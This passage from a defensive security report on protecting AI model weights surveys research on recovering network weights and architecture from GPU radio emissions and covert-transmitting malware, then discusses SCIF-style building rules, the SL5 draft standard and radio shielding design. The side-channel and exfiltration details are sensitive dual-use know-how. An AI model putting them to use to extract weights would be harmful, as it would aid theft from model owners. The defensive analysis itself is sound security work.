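Once Horvath and colleagues had lined up the traces in time, testing the candidates took about six minutes for each 16-bit weight. At that rate, one machine would need about 60 years to recover all 5.3 million parameters of the network, and a thousand machines would need three weeks. They judged that extracting the whole model was beyond their own computing resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state. A trillion-parameter model would take about 11 million machine-years at the same rate. Better methods will lower this figure,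 and it would be much smaller for an adapter.

The first layer was also the easiest to attack on the newer board. In deeper layers, each stored result depends on four 8-bit weights, so an attacker would have to test about 4.3 billion combinations. An attacker can avoid this by finding inputs that make three of the four weight-input products zero, but the team did not show that this works in deeper layers.

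*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, March 2026) extended this work to the Tensor Cores, the parts of an Nvidia GPU that specialise in multiplying matrices and do most of the arithmetic in large models. The researchers again used a Jetson Orin Nano and a close probe. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer test network by choosing inputs that isolated one weight at a time.

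GPU cores run threads in groups of 32, and the threads in a group carry out the same instruction together. Earlier attacks predicted the signal of a single thread and treated the others as noise. *Kraken* added up the predictions for all the threads in a group that were using the same weight. It also combined moments in the run when the same weight was applied to different inputs. In one example, combining three such moments was enough to find the weight after about 10,000 traces.

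The paper gives the average number of traces needed without combining moments as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. It contrasts this with the millions of traces *BarraCUDA* required. But *BarraCUDA* also reported an average of 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the same type of board, so the saving may be smaller than the comparison suggests. The more important advance is that the attack works on Tensor Cores, whose greater parallelism might have been expected to hide the weights.

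### One metre away, through glass

The *Kraken* team also tried to detect weights without a probe. They ran Llama 3.2 1B on an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, and placed an antenna 100 centimetres from the chip, with a glass panel in between. They tuned it to 2.565 GHz, the frequency of the GPU's core clock, because they expected that signal to carry more detail about the numbers themselves than the memory clock's, which is much stronger. This difference in signal strength helps explain why architecture has leaked over longer distances than weights.

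In this model, each stored result combines eight weights. The team assumed they already knew the first seven and looked for the eighth. They ruled out values that do not occur in the model's first layer, which left 5,106 candidates. They recorded 500 traces for each of 4,000 inputs, or 2 million in all, and averaged each set of 500 to reduce noise.

They did this for one weight in each of three matrices. The true weight ranked first in one, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. A weight would rank in the top twelve by chance about once in 425 attempts, so three such results are good evidence that the signal contains information about the weights. However, the paper presents these results as examples and gives no success rate for a larger number of weights.

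A real thief would not know the other seven weights. Horvath and colleagues suggest holding the combined contribution of the seven constant and guessing that sum along with the eighth weight. There are 4.3 billion possible sums for each of the 5,106 candidates, or about 22 trillion combinations for a single weight. The attacker also has little control over the numbers entering a language model's first layer, because the model converts each token of text into a fixed list of numbers beforehand. The team suggests that keeping the sum constant might require an advanced technique such as disturbing the chip with a laser, for which the attacker would need the machine on a workbench.

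A thief could also recover the weights one at a time, using those already found to narrow the search for the next. But if the true weight ranked fifth among the candidates and the thief took the top one, the error would carry over into the next calculation.

The team assumed that the target was a published model with a private adapter, so the attacker would know everything except the adapter. This assumption matters a lot for a site that holds a secret model, because correlation analysis depends on knowing the inputs to each multiplication. Even a thief who knew the exact text of a prompt would not know the numbers a secret model converts it into, because the conversion table is part of the weights.

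Horvath and colleagues describe the far-field attack as a proof of concept and say that exploiting it "is not yet practical". They also say metal shielding would solve the far-field problem without software changes. Shielding would do little against an attacker who can put a probe inside it.

| Experiment | Target | Position of the sensor | Traces | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia and colleagues | GPUs | Within a few millimetres of the power cable | One batch of inputs | Architecture |
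| Liang and colleagues | RTX 2080 | 2 m, in the open and through drywall | Read by eye from single traces | Main layers of two known networks |
| Xiao and colleagues | Five consumer GPUs | Up to 6 m | About 0.12 seconds of signal | Architecture |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5 | Underside of the board | About 84,500 for training | Output words and the meaning of prompts |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano | Beside capacitors on the board | Up to 20 million | 9,564 parameters |
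| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano | Beside capacitors on the board | 300,000 on average | 316 weights |
| *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano | Above the chip | 100,000 or 300,000 on average | 288 weights |
| *Kraken* | RTX 4090 | 100 cm, through glass | 2 million | Rankings for three weights, with seven neighbours of each assumed known |

### Software that makes the memory transmit

Malicious software inside the machine removes most of these difficulties. In the *BitJabber* experiment, Zhan and colleagues wrote a program that varied how quickly it accessed a computer's memory. Each speed produced a signal at a slightly different offset from the memory clock's frequency, and a nearby receiver could tell the speeds apart. Using two speeds, one for 0 and one for 1, gave the 100 kbit/s rate, with about three bits in a thousand wrong. Using more speeds gave the 300 kbit/s rate. The program needed only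 ordinary user privileges.

At 100 kbit/s, the program could send a 16-bit weight through a 15-centimetre concrete wall in less than 0.2 milliseconds. *Kraken* recorded 2 million traces from a metre away to rank candidates for such a weight, and was right in one case out of three. The program does not need statistics because it can read the data directly and resend anything the receiver misses.

Preventing the host computer from accessing weights and keys would limit what a program running there could transmit, but a program on the accelerator would be more dangerous. Liang and colleagues found that a GPU's memory accesses also change the strength of its clock signal, so a program on the accelerator could probably transmit data in the same way, though neither team tested this.

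### What carries over to a hall of accelerators

These experiments tested commercially available devices one at a time. Nobody appears to have published a study that recovers weights from a data-centre GPU's radio emissions, at any distance, or that measures what can be learned about a model from the emissions of the full rack of accelerators running it. In *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey of roughly 30 to 40 studies, Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026) point out that new kinds of AI hardware come to market before anyone fully understands their side channels. Any conclusion about a large data hall is therefore partly an extrapolation from gaming cards and hobby boards.

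Processing inputs in large batches offers less protection than one might expect. *BarraCUDA* reports that going from one input at a time to 16 raised the number of traces needed only from 300,000 to 500,000. *Kraken* reports a detectable effect of the weights from 25 centimetres away with a batch of 128, but all 128 inputs were copies of the same one. A public service mixes requests from many customers, so an attacker who sent one of them would know only a small part of what the chip was doing. At a site devoted to internal research, an outsider could not send requests at all.

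Large batches help an attacker who is trying to learn a model's architecture. Maia and colleagues found that the signal grew stronger with batch size until all the GPU's cores were busy. Accelerators in data centres spend much of their time with all their cores busy.

Having many machines in a hall could make eavesdropping harder or easier. If a thousand accelerators radiate equally and work out of step, an antenna outside the hall receives each one's signal at 30 dB below the total. But a large model often runs across a group of accelerators that work through its layers in step, and their signals might reinforce the pattern. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the signals of GPUs that work on different layers, but leave this to future work. A receiver hidden inside a rack would pick up nearby accelerators far more strongly than the rest of the hall.

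Distance makes stealing weights much harder. The number of traces needed is roughly inversely proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio. Moving from 1 metre to 32 metres lowers that ratio by about 30 dB, so the *Kraken* experiment would require 2 billion traces instead of 2 million. Even at a hundred usable runs a second, recording them would take more than seven months, during which the owner might well replace the model. A directional antenna would recover some of the lost signal, but walls and metal racks would weaken it further. Data-centre accelerators also usually have their memory in the same package as the processor, with much shorter connections than on a gaming card, so the memory signal that has revealed model architecture may be weaker too.

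A probe planted inside the machine is a more serious threat to weights. Removing the metal plate that liquid cooling puts over the chip would soon make a working accelerator overheat, but a probe fitted during manufacture or repair might not need to disturb it. The probes in *BarraCUDA* sat beside capacitors, and the one in the Raspberry Pi experiment was under the board. The *BarraCUDA* team expects a large GPU to require several probes, because the work is spread over many more processing units. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access. Software can also make the signals harder to interpret, for example by shuffling the order of the multiplications, though this slows the computation somewhat.

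No published method makes it practical to steal a frontier model's weights by radio from outside the machine, and modest improvements would not change that. Thiergart and colleagues assume attackers whose skills are years ahead of anything public, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that such attackers could do it. On this evidence, passive theft of weights is a poor reason to pay for a shielded building. Much better reasons are to block malicious software that transmits on purpose and to keep a model's architecture secret from someone in the next room. Protecting encryption keys may be another, since keys are short and, as Horvath and colleagues note, other researchers have already attacked encryption through far-field emissions.

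An owner can run their own tests without waiting for the missing research. They already have the hardware, the model and its weights, so they can place an antenna at the wall of the hall and check whether the signal changes when they change one layer or one weight. This is far easier than the thief's task, and it would show how much of the signal the building and racks already block before the owner decides on any shielding.

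## Laying out and building the secure area

A site's layout determines how close an eavesdropper can bring a receiver to the machines and how easily an intruder can reach the racks with a probe or storage drive.

### Choosing the land

*Data Center Security Principles* (2026), from the Security Industry Association, a US trade body, calls for security staff to help choose a site before the company buys land or signs a lease. They should consider who the neighbours are and who might replace them, which jurisdiction applies, and whether the site could meet its security standard without very expensive additions.

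A large plot keeps eavesdroppers at a distance. In free space, a radio signal weakens by 6 dB each time the distance doubles, so moving the fence from 10 metres away to 80 metres reduces the signal there by 18 dB, to a sixty-fourth of its power.

As with a shield, the benefit of distance depends on the signal's initial strength. In a 1 MHz band, a signal that arrives 30 dB above the noise at 10 metres could carry about 10 Mbit/s, and still 4 Mbit/s at 80 metres. If the signal only equals the noise at 10 metres, moving to 80 metres cuts the capacity from 1 Mbit/s to 23 kbit/s. Distance is therefore most useful when the building has already weakened the signal. An eavesdropper can recover part of the loss with a better antenna.

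The land needed grows quickly as the margin widens. A building 100 metres square needs 1.4 hectares with a 10-metre margin on every side and 6.8 hectares with an 80-metre margin. Another 18 dB of attenuation would require a 640-metre margin and about 190 hectares. At that point shielding is probably cheaper, unless the company already owns a large campus and can put the secure building in the middle.

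Only ground that the owner controls should count as protective distance. TEMPEST specialists use the term "inspectable space" for the area around the equipment where eavesdropping is impractical or where the owner has the legal authority to find and remove an eavesdropper. A public road or another tenant's office on the floor above does not qualify. Distance also weakens signals much less when they leave along cables and pipes.

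### What makes a room a SCIF

US intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive material in SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), and Thiergart and colleagues base their building rules on the standards for these facilities. The governing directive, Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, dates from 2010. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) gives the practical detail, including the spacing of wall studs.

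The SL5 draft cites that edition, version 1.5, but a later one exists. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's revised edition (2021), version 1.5.1, appears to be the one in force. NAVFAC (2024), the US Navy's construction command, still listed it as the governing document in October 2024. Its covering memorandum concerns spaces for allied personnel, so the rules on walls and doors have probably not changed. Builders also use the Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), known as UFC 4-010-05, which turns the specifications into design guidance for military projects. (A SAPF is a similar facility for special access programmes.)

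An AI company can't get a SCIF simply because its weights are valuable. SCIFs are for one category of intelligence material, and even Top Secret information outside that category does not require one. Each military SCIF project needs a government sponsor and approval based on a clear operational need that no existing SCIF can meet. A company without a sponsor can still build a SCIF-equivalent area by following the construction rules. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that manufacturers' claims that their ready-made rooms meet SCIF standards may be inaccurate.

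### Layers around the secure area

In the specifications, "security in depth" means outer layers of protection that make an intruder more likely to be noticed before reaching the SCIF. Any one of these is enough: a compound with its own response force, a building with controlled entrances, lifts and stairs, alarmed offices around the SCIF, or a fence with controlled gates. Security in depth is required abroad and optional in the United States, where a site that has it may qualify for lighter walls and a slower alarm response.

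The Department of Defense recommends grouping rooms inside the building by security level, so that people pass through each level to reach the next. In a large facility, the most sensitive area should be in the centre of the building, on an upper floor or in the basement. Nobody should have to cross it to reach a less sensitive room or a fire exit. Plant rooms and general building services should be outside it, which keeps many maintenance workers out.

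### Walls, doors and ducts

The type of wall depends partly on how the occupants store their material. In closed storage, they lock everything in government-approved safes when they are not using it, while in open storage they can leave it out. A machine hall is open storage in practice, because racks of accelerators can't be locked in a safe while they are running.

| Wall | Construction | Typical use |
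|---|---|---|
| A | Three layers of 16 mm plasterboard on studs, with sound insulation | Closed storage, rooms staffed around the clock, or open storage with security in depth |
| B | As Wall A, plus steel mesh fixed to the studs | Open storage without security in depth |
| C | Three layers of plasterboard, with plywood at least 13 mm thick under the inner layer | Open storage without security in depth |
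| Vault | 20 cm of reinforced concrete, or 6 mm steel plate where concrete is impractical | Open storage at the most threatened sites abroad |

Wall A is similar to a good office partition, and someone with a power saw could get through it quickly. A SCIF relies on alarms and guards for much of its protection against forced entry. A company can also use an existing brick or concrete wall if it is at least as strong as the rules require.

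Walls have to run from the structural floor to the underside of the floor or roof above. Offices and data halls often have raised floors and suspended ceilings, and a wall that stops at either leaves a gap that someone could crawl through. The floor and ceiling must resist entry and block sound to the same standard as the walls. Builders have to finish and paint the full height of the wall, including the part above a suspended ceiling, so that an inspector can see whether anyone has cut a hole and patched it.

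Each SCIF has one main door, with a combination lock, a deadbolt and electronic access control. Emergency exits have no handle or lock on the outside, and their alarms stay on all day and night. Every pedestrian door needs a closer that cannot hold it open. The specifications discourage windows, especially on the ground floor. Any window must stay shut permanently and block sight and sound. Windows less than 5.5 metres above the ground also need an alarm and protection against forced entry.

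Ducts need barriers when a person could fit through them, which means the opening is larger than 620 square centimetres and measures at least 15 centimetres in both directions. The usual barrier is a grid of steel bars welded 15 centimetres apart, with a hatch for inspecting it. Liquid cooling pipes are easier to secure because they are much narrower than air ducts, but metal pipes can carry signals out. Builders have to seal the gap around each pipe, duct and cable on both sides of the wall, and ground metal pipes or fit a non-conductive section where the TEMPEST review calls for it.

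### Alarms and the time to respond

Doors and other openings large enough for a person have sensors that detect when they are opened. Motion sensors cover the places where material is stored and the routes to it, but need not cover every corner. They are useful only when the room is empty, so a hall staffed at all hours would depend on its technicians to notice an intruder.

For SCIFs in the United States, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center sets these limits on how long guards can take to respond:

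| Storage | Security in depth? | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Either | 15 minutes |
| Open | Yes | 15 minutes |
| Open | No | 5 minutes |

Thiergart and colleagues cite these rules but give only two cases, 5 minutes for open storage and 15 for closed. They also require security in depth, and with that in place, the government's rules would allow 15 minutes even for open storage. Their draft is therefore stricter than its source, and they don't say whether this is deliberate.

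A five-minute limit on guard response suits a machine hall better than a 15-minute one. Copying a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per weight through a 10 Gbit/s port would take about 13 minutes. An intruder who could reach readable weights through such a port might finish before guards arrived at 15 minutes, but would have less than half the file after five. Encryption and locked ports should prevent the copying anyway. Planting a hidden device takes less time than copying the weights, so guards who find nobody inside still need to have the racks checked.

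### Builders and the accrediting official

During construction, an attacker has a rare chance to hide a device inside a wall. Before anyone signs a construction contract, a site security manager has to write a security plan covering identity checks, searches and the handling of drawings. Military projects may not label a SCIF as such on their building plans, so they use names such as "Restricted Area".

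Under the specifications, the preferred builders in the United States are US companies that employ US citizens, but lawful permanent residents and certain other protected people may also do the work. The rules are stricter abroad, particularly for finish work, which includes closing up the walls. Only Americans with a security clearance may do finish work, and the threat in the country determines whether that clearance must be Secret or Top Secret. At high-threat sites, trained observers also watch uncleared workers. A private company can copy the searches and supervision, but it should take legal advice before copying the citizenship rule, because US law generally forbids employers from selecting workers by citizenship unless a law or government contract requires it.

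The site security manager inspects the work and must report any departure from the plan to the accrediting official within three business days. This official is the government officer who approves the design and decides whether the finished room can open. The official can accept an unusual method if it protects at least as well as the standard one. Falling short of the standard requires a formal waiver, and so does exceeding it, which discourages agencies from paying for protection they don't need.

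### Whether to shield at all

Some SCIFs have no radio shielding, though many people assume they all do. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, an article in In Compliance Magazine, reports growing confusion in the industry over what SCIF rules require, including the difference between ICD 705 and the shielding specification NSA 94-106.

Shielding is subject to a separate review, in which the site's security staff describe the equipment and its surroundings in a TEMPEST addendum and a certified TEMPEST authority recommends the most cost-effective measures. Builders may not install shielding, filters or other potentially expensive measures without the accrediting official's approval. According to the Department of Defense, facilities on military bases in the United States normally need only to keep red and black equipment apart. A site may need more if it is off a base, close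 to a foreign organisation, or shares a wall, floor or ceiling with a non-government tenant.

An AI company in a leased data centre could meet all three of those conditions, but it has no government reviewer to tell it how to respond. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that industry standards rarely recommend sufficient control of emanations outside classified settings. The company would have to commission its own review, ideally based on measurements at the boundary.

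### The SL5 draft's version

Thiergart and colleagues adapt these rules for private sites. Their draft was still at version 0.1 after an update on 4 June 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*, 2026). The agenda for a workshop that NIST, the US standards agency, planned for July includes a talk on the draft and another on a standard for SL3 (NIST, *AIDC Security Workshop Agenda*, 2026).

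All equipment on the protected network must be in a Red Zone, as must every place where staff use the network, though a Black Zone can be in the same building. The draft bans windows in Red Zones unless safety codes require them. It doesn't specify whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building, which greatly affects the cost.

Each entrance and exit needs a vestibule with two interlocking doors, identity checks by more than one method, and sensors to detect someone following another person in. SCIFs have vestibules only where practical, mainly to block the view inside and muffle speech. In the draft, vestibules are for controlling entry, so one designed for an ordinary SCIF might not be good enough.

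Only people at the highest of the draft's five staff vetting levels may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Read literally, the second rule would require two people in the hall day and night, even when no one is working there. That would take 336 staff hours a week, or more than eight full-time employees before holidays and sickness. It seems more likely that the rule applies only while someone is working inside, but the draft should make clear whether it does.

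The draft bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing from Red Zones. SCIFs also exclude cameras, although a camera outside can cover the main entrance. The ban removes equipment that an attacker could take over, but it also leaves no recording to check if someone later finds a strange device in a rack. Commercial data centres usually film their aisles for this purpose. Without cameras, the main safeguard against a dishonest technician is a colleague who understands the work well enough to spot something wrong.

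### Can a company certify itself?

The draft assigns accreditation to the company's chief security officer or its site security manager. In a government project, the site security manager gathers the evidence and someone else judges it. If the manager does both, nobody else has to assess the building.

A chief security officer is less involved in the work, but has the same employer as the people who want the hall to open. Idle accelerators are expensive, and a failed inspection could keep them idle for weeks. An official from another organisation faces much less personal risk in refusing to open a hall.

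Self-certification may still be worthwhile, because government accreditation isn't available to most companies, and a company that follows a detailed checklist will find faults it would otherwise miss. Government officials also rely heavily on the site manager's records, because they can't see inside a finished wall. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge the problem and list the value of self-certification among their open questions.

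Self-certification can show that a company has checked its own work, but it gives outsiders little reason to trust the result. A reasonable compromise would be for the site security manager to prepare the evidence, an outside assessor with no stake in the opening date to inspect the building, and the chief security officer to sign only after seeing the assessor's findings. The assessor would have to start before the walls are closed. Keeping full records would also help if the company later took on government work, because intelligence agencies can refuse to accredit an existing special-access facility as a SCIF if its construction documents are incomplete.

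### A laboratory test used as a building rule

The draft requires Red Zones to have TEMPEST countermeasures "per" TEMPEST/1-92, which its references list under the full title *Compromising Emanations Laboratory Test Requirements, Electromagnetics*. A laboratory test can measure how much a piece of equipment emits, but it does not specify how much a wall must block or how far a rack should be from a telephone line.

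The draft gives an attenuation figure for shielded racks but none for the walls of a Red Zone, and it lists the zone's TEMPEST classification as an open question. Two builders bidding for a contract could therefore quote for very different walls and both claim to comply, and the owner would have no agreed figure to test the walls against.

For installation, the Department of Defense refers builders to TEMPEST/1-13, which covers separating red and black equipment. One rule that draws on it requires phone lockers to be at least 3 metres from equipment that processes unencrypted classified information. The draft could use TEMPEST/1-13 for layout, keep the laboratory test for buying equipment, and set a separate attenuation figure for the walls. It also needs a step like the government's TEMPEST review, because it now calls for shielding in every Red Zone, even where distance already gives enough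 protection.

### When the room is a data hall

SCIF rules suit a room where a stable group of people work with documents and computers. A large machine hall has few people in it, but technicians keep coming in to replace failed parts. If a hall has 20 two-hour repair visits a day and each needs an escort, escorting takes 280 hours a week, the full-time work of seven people vetted at the highest level. The draft reserves that level for custodians of the weights, so the escort rule, which is meant to limit access, would increase the number of people who have access.

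Operators could leave failed machines switched off and repair them in batches, with two vetted employees supervising each session, though they would need to buy spare capacity. They could also design racks so that technicians can replace pumps and power supplies without opening the part that holds the accelerators.

Other SCIF practices work badly in a hall. When an uncleared visitor is inside a SCIF, staff have to warn the occupants, often with a flashing light, so that the occupants can stop sensitive conversations and cover their work. In a busy hall, the light would be on most of the time. The rules also advise bringing power and signal cables in at a single point, but a hall that must keep running through a power failure may need two supplies on separate routes, which leaves the owner with two entry points to protect.

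Large equipment needs large doors. The Department of Defense advises against double doors and allows roll-up doors only where nobody holds sensitive discussions, because they can't block sound well enough. A company therefore has good reason to ban such discussions in the machine hall and save the cost of soundproofing it for speech.

### Rooms where people work with the model

Staff rooms have different needs because people talk in them, display results on screens and remember what they read, but seldom need the weights on a machine in the room. The draft bans interactive programming inside a Weight Enclave, so researchers have to work from outside it.

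Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose that outside auditors study models in secure reading rooms. In these SCIF-style rooms, auditors would hand in their phones on arrival and couldn't carry data out. As examples of the danger, they cite Meta's LLaMA, which leaked within a week of its announcement to researchers, and a model that reportedly leaked in 2024 after the French company Mistral shared it with business partners. They believe such rooms could be cost-effective in AI hubs and universities, but have not calculated the costs.

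An auditor can remember a training method seen in a reading room, even if the room prevents them from copying weights onto a drive, so the company still has to decide what each visitor may see.

| | Machine hall | Staff rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Main losses to prevent | Weights and keys | Research methods, model outputs and conversations |
| Main physical threats | Planted devices, tampering and deliberate transmission | Phones, overheard speech and visible screens |
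| Sound control for speech | Unnecessary if the company bans sensitive discussions | Needed wherever people discuss protected work |
| Access | A few vetted technicians, working in pairs | More people, each limited to their own project |
| Access to weights | Direct | Through a terminal with limited output |

The draft applies the same entry rule to both kinds of space. Since every place with access to the protected network must be in a Red Zone, a researcher who never handles weights would still need the highest vetting level or a constant escort. That would be hard to sustain in remote offices, for example in San Francisco, which some companies will probably use, according to the draft. A separate category for staff rooms would be more practical, with strict control of speech, screens and phones but a lower vetting level.

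### How secure areas fail

Late changes are expensive because much of the protection is inside the walls. When a SCIF needs radio shielding, builders put foil between the two inner layers of plasterboard. If the TEMPEST review requires foil after the wall is finished, they have to strip off the inner layer and may have to replace the doors as well. The Department of Defense therefore asks for the TEMPEST addendum during early design, even if some details are missing.

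Its guidance also includes photographs of walls that failed. One has a gap at the top, where the plasterboard should meet the underside of the floor above. Another has an opening around a duct, with unfinished plasterboard beside it. Faults like these are often above a suspended ceiling, where few people look. Adding a cable can create new ones, and a data hall may need new cables and pipes with each generation of accelerators. Builders can reduce later drilling by installing spare conduits at the start, filled and capped until needed. They can also build a thin second wall inside the first to carry sockets and cables, which leaves the secure wall intact.

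Even a well-built wall won't keep people out if someone props the door open. Automatic closers and alarms help, but people will work around a door that makes their job too difficult. The designer should make the vestibule long enough for the largest rack, its trolley and the crew moving it, so that one door is always shut during a delivery. Otherwise, the crew will ask someone to turn off the interlock on delivery days, when there are more strangers on site than usual.

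## Shielding rooms and racks against radio leakage

The walls of an ordinary secure room do little to stop radio signals. Zhan and colleagues' transmitting program and Xiao and colleagues' hidden receiver both worked through concrete. A closed metal box blocks radio signals far better, and engineers can build one around a single rack, a few racks, a room or a whole building. Most of the difficulty comes from the openings it needs for people, air, power and data.

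### How metal blocks radio waves

A metal sheet reflects most of a radio wave at its surface and absorbs much of the rest.

Reflection depends on impedance, the ratio of a wave's electric field to its magnetic field. This ratio is 377 ohms in open air but only a few hundredths of an ohm at the surface of a steel sheet at 800 MHz. Because of this mismatch, the sheet reflects nearly all of the wave, and reflection alone weakens the signal by about 70 dB.

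The part of the wave that enters the metal drives electric currents, which lose their energy as heat. The field shrinks by a factor of 2.718 over each "skin depth" of metal:

δ = √(ρ / (π × f × μ))

Here δ is the skin depth, ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, f is the frequency and μ is the permeability, which measures how strongly the metal responds to a magnetic field. Power varies with the square of the field, so each skin depth of metal absorbs 20 × log₁₀(2.718), or about 8.7 dB.

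MIRI gives the skin depth of mild steel as roughly 7 micrometres at 800 MHz, one of the memory-clock frequencies that Zhan and colleagues used. A sheet 1 millimetre thick is therefore about 140 skin depths and absorbs more than 1,200 dB, so in practice nothing gets through it. Even a sheet 0.08 millimetres thick, about as thick as paper, would absorb 100 dB, so builders choose thicker steel for its strength and because thin sheets warp or burn through during welding.

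### Why slow magnetic fields still get out

Skin depth grows as frequency falls. At 50 Hz it is about 2 millimetres in steel with a permeability 200 times that of air, so a 1-millimetre sheet absorbs only 4 or 5 dB. Reflection adds little, because the field close to a cable or power supply is mostly magnetic. Such a field has a much lower impedance than a wave in open air, so its mismatch with the metal is small.

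A Faraday cage, meaning any closed metal enclosure, can therefore block gigahertz signals completely and still let low-frequency magnetic ones through. In *ODINI*, software produced such a signal by varying the load on a computer's processor cores, and the signal carried at most 40 bit/s. MIRI also cites *MAGNETO*, in which a signal carried 5 bit/s over 12.5 centimetres through a Faraday bag, and purpose-built coils that sent 100 bit/s through 1 millimetre of aluminium at 2 kHz. At that frequency, the aluminium is about half a skin depth thick.

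Even at 5 bit/s, a 256-bit key would leak in less than a minute. Distance is a better defence than thicker metal. Doubling the sheet's thickness to 2 millimetres adds 4 or 5 dB at 50 Hz, while doubling the distance to a small magnetic source can add 18 dB. A machine that holds keys should therefore stand a few metres inside the controlled area and away from any wall a stranger can touch.

### Seams and doors

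At radio frequencies, the gaps in a shield matter much more than the metal. A narrow slit can leak as badly as a wide hole because leakage depends mostly on the length of the opening. A slit half a wavelength long acts as an efficient antenna, and the shield around it gives almost no protection. Each tenfold reduction in length restores about 20 dB. A 1.9-centimetre gap therefore leaves a shield with only about 20 dB of protection at 800 MHz and almost none at 10 GHz.

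An enclosure's worst gap largely determines how well it shields. NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (NSA 94-106, 1994) makes this a formal rule by counting the lowest attenuation found anywhere in the tests as the attenuation of the whole enclosure. A room with excellent panels and one 40 dB door seal is therefore rated at 40 dB.

NAVFAC's *TEMPEST Demountable Transportable Modular Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielded Enclosure* (2026), a guide that US military designers adapt for each contract, limits the spacing of cover screws on the protected side of filter cabinets to about a tenth of the shortest wavelength. That is 3 centimetres at 1 GHz but only 3 millimetres at 10 GHz, which is too close for ordinary screws, so the conductive gasket under the cover has to do most of the sealing. Paint or corrosion on the metal beneath the gasket can open a gap that nobody can see.

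Doors are harder still, because they have to make a continuous electrical seal each time they close, dozens of times a day. USACE's *RFI/EMI Shielding* (2007), an older guide from the US Army Corps of Engineers, describes the usual design, in which a brass blade around the edge of the door slides between two rows of springy metal fingers in the frame. The fingers press on the blade from both sides, and technicians can replace them when they wear out. Another type has no fingers and uses compressed air to press the door against a flat metal strip at least 75 millimetres wide.

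USACE expects a well-maintained door to last 15 years and 100,000 cycles of opening and closing. In a hall with 20 repair visits a day, each entrance door would open about 40 times a day, or 14,600 times a year, and reach 100,000 cycles in less than seven years. NAVFAC warns designers against doors tested to fewer than 50,000 cycles, but its own closure test runs for only 5,000, which a door in this hall would reach in about four months. A buyer should write the 50,000-cycle figure into the contract.

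The blade at the bottom of the frame also obstructs wheels. USACE calls for portable ramps to protect it from carts, since a dent would open a gap. The Department of Defense notes that such doors may not meet US accessibility standards and that temporary ramps do not solve the problem.

A shielded door may also need a second door. According to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2*, no door on the market combines the sound control a SCIF normally needs with the radio attenuation specified in NSA 94-106. High-security locks also leak radio signals, and taking one apart to fit it into a shielded door voids its security rating. Builders therefore put the lock and soundproofing on one door and the radio seal on another.

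If only one of the two doors has a radio seal, the shield opens every time someone walks in. USACE's vestibules have a shielded door at each end and an interlock that keeps one of them shut. A hall with both continuous shielding and a soundproof, high-security entrance may need three doors, and the designer has to allow space for them from the start.

### How a vent can pass air and block radio

A row of narrow metal tubes can let air through while blocking radio, because a wave can't travel down a tube that is too narrow for it. The longest wave that fits in a round tube of diameter D has a wavelength of about 1.71 × D in open air. The corresponding frequency is called the cutoff:

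cutoff in GHz = 176 / (D in millimetres)

Below the cutoff, the field fades along the tube instead of travelling through it. Well below the cutoff, it shrinks by a factor of 2.718 for every 1.71 × D / 2π of length. Each such step is worth 8.7 dB, so a tube of length L gives

attenuation = 8.7 × (2π / 1.71) × (L / D) ≈ 32 dB × (L / D)

A tube as long as it is wide gives about 32 dB of attenuation, and one five times as long gives 160 dB. The protection weakens as the signal's frequency, f, approaches the cutoff, so the decibel figure must be multiplied by √(1 − (f / cutoff)²).

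An open air duct 30 centimetres square would pass all signals above about 500 MHz, including those from the memory clock. Builders fill such an opening with metal honeycomb, which divides it into thousands of small tubes. NAVFAC's guide includes a honeycomb with cells 6.35 millimetres wide and 25.4 millimetres deep. The cutoff is about 28 GHz if the cells are treated as round. The depth is four times the width, so the formula gives 128 dB of attenuation at low frequencies, 119 dB at 10 GHz and 97 dB at 18 GHz. A real panel may attenuate less if its cells make poor contact with one another or with the wall.

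The same guide requires every tube to be at least five times as long as it is wide, but none of the depths it lists is enough for its largest cells. A designer following both rules has to choose smaller cells or a thicker panel.

Fibre-optic cables can enter through a similar tube, because glass does not conduct electricity. An empty tube 6 millimetres wide and 30 millimetres long gives about 150 dB of attenuation at 10 GHz. Glass slows radio waves, so filling the tube completely with it would roughly halve the cutoff frequency, but about 117 dB would remain. A tube 20 millimetres wide has a cutoff below 9 GHz, so a 10 GHz signal would pass through it however long it was. To bring in hundreds of fibres, a builder should use many narrow tubes instead of one wide one.

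No metal may pass through these tubes. A wire down the middle turns the tube into a coaxial cable, which has no cutoff and carries signals of any frequency. Many fibre cables contain a metal sheath or a steel strand for strength, and NAVFAC bans both from the openings.

Cooling water creates a similar problem because it slows radio waves about ninefold, which lowers a pipe's cutoff frequency. A pipe 25 millimetres wide has a cutoff of 7 GHz when empty and about 0.8 GHz when full. Although the water absorbs part of the signal, a designer who treated the pipe as empty would greatly overestimate its attenuation. For pipes wider than 100 millimetres, NAVFAC suggests an insert that divides the flow into narrower channels.

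### What NSA 94-106 requires

Buyers often use "NSA 94-106" to mean 100 dB of shielding. NSA released a copy of the specification in 2000 after an appeal under the Freedom of Information Act, although In Compliance Magazine describes it as unavailable to the public. The specification covers frequencies from 1 kHz to 10 GHz and treats magnetic fields, electric fields and plane waves separately, because a shield that stops one may not stop another. Magnetic and electric fields dominate close to a source, and farther away the radiation travels freely as plane waves.

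| Field | Test frequencies | Position of the antennas |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic | 1 kHz, 10 kHz, 100 kHz, 1 MHz | On opposite sides of the wall, 61 cm apart plus the wall's thickness |
| Electric | 1 kHz, 10 kHz, 100 kHz, 1 MHz, 10 MHz | As for magnetic fields |
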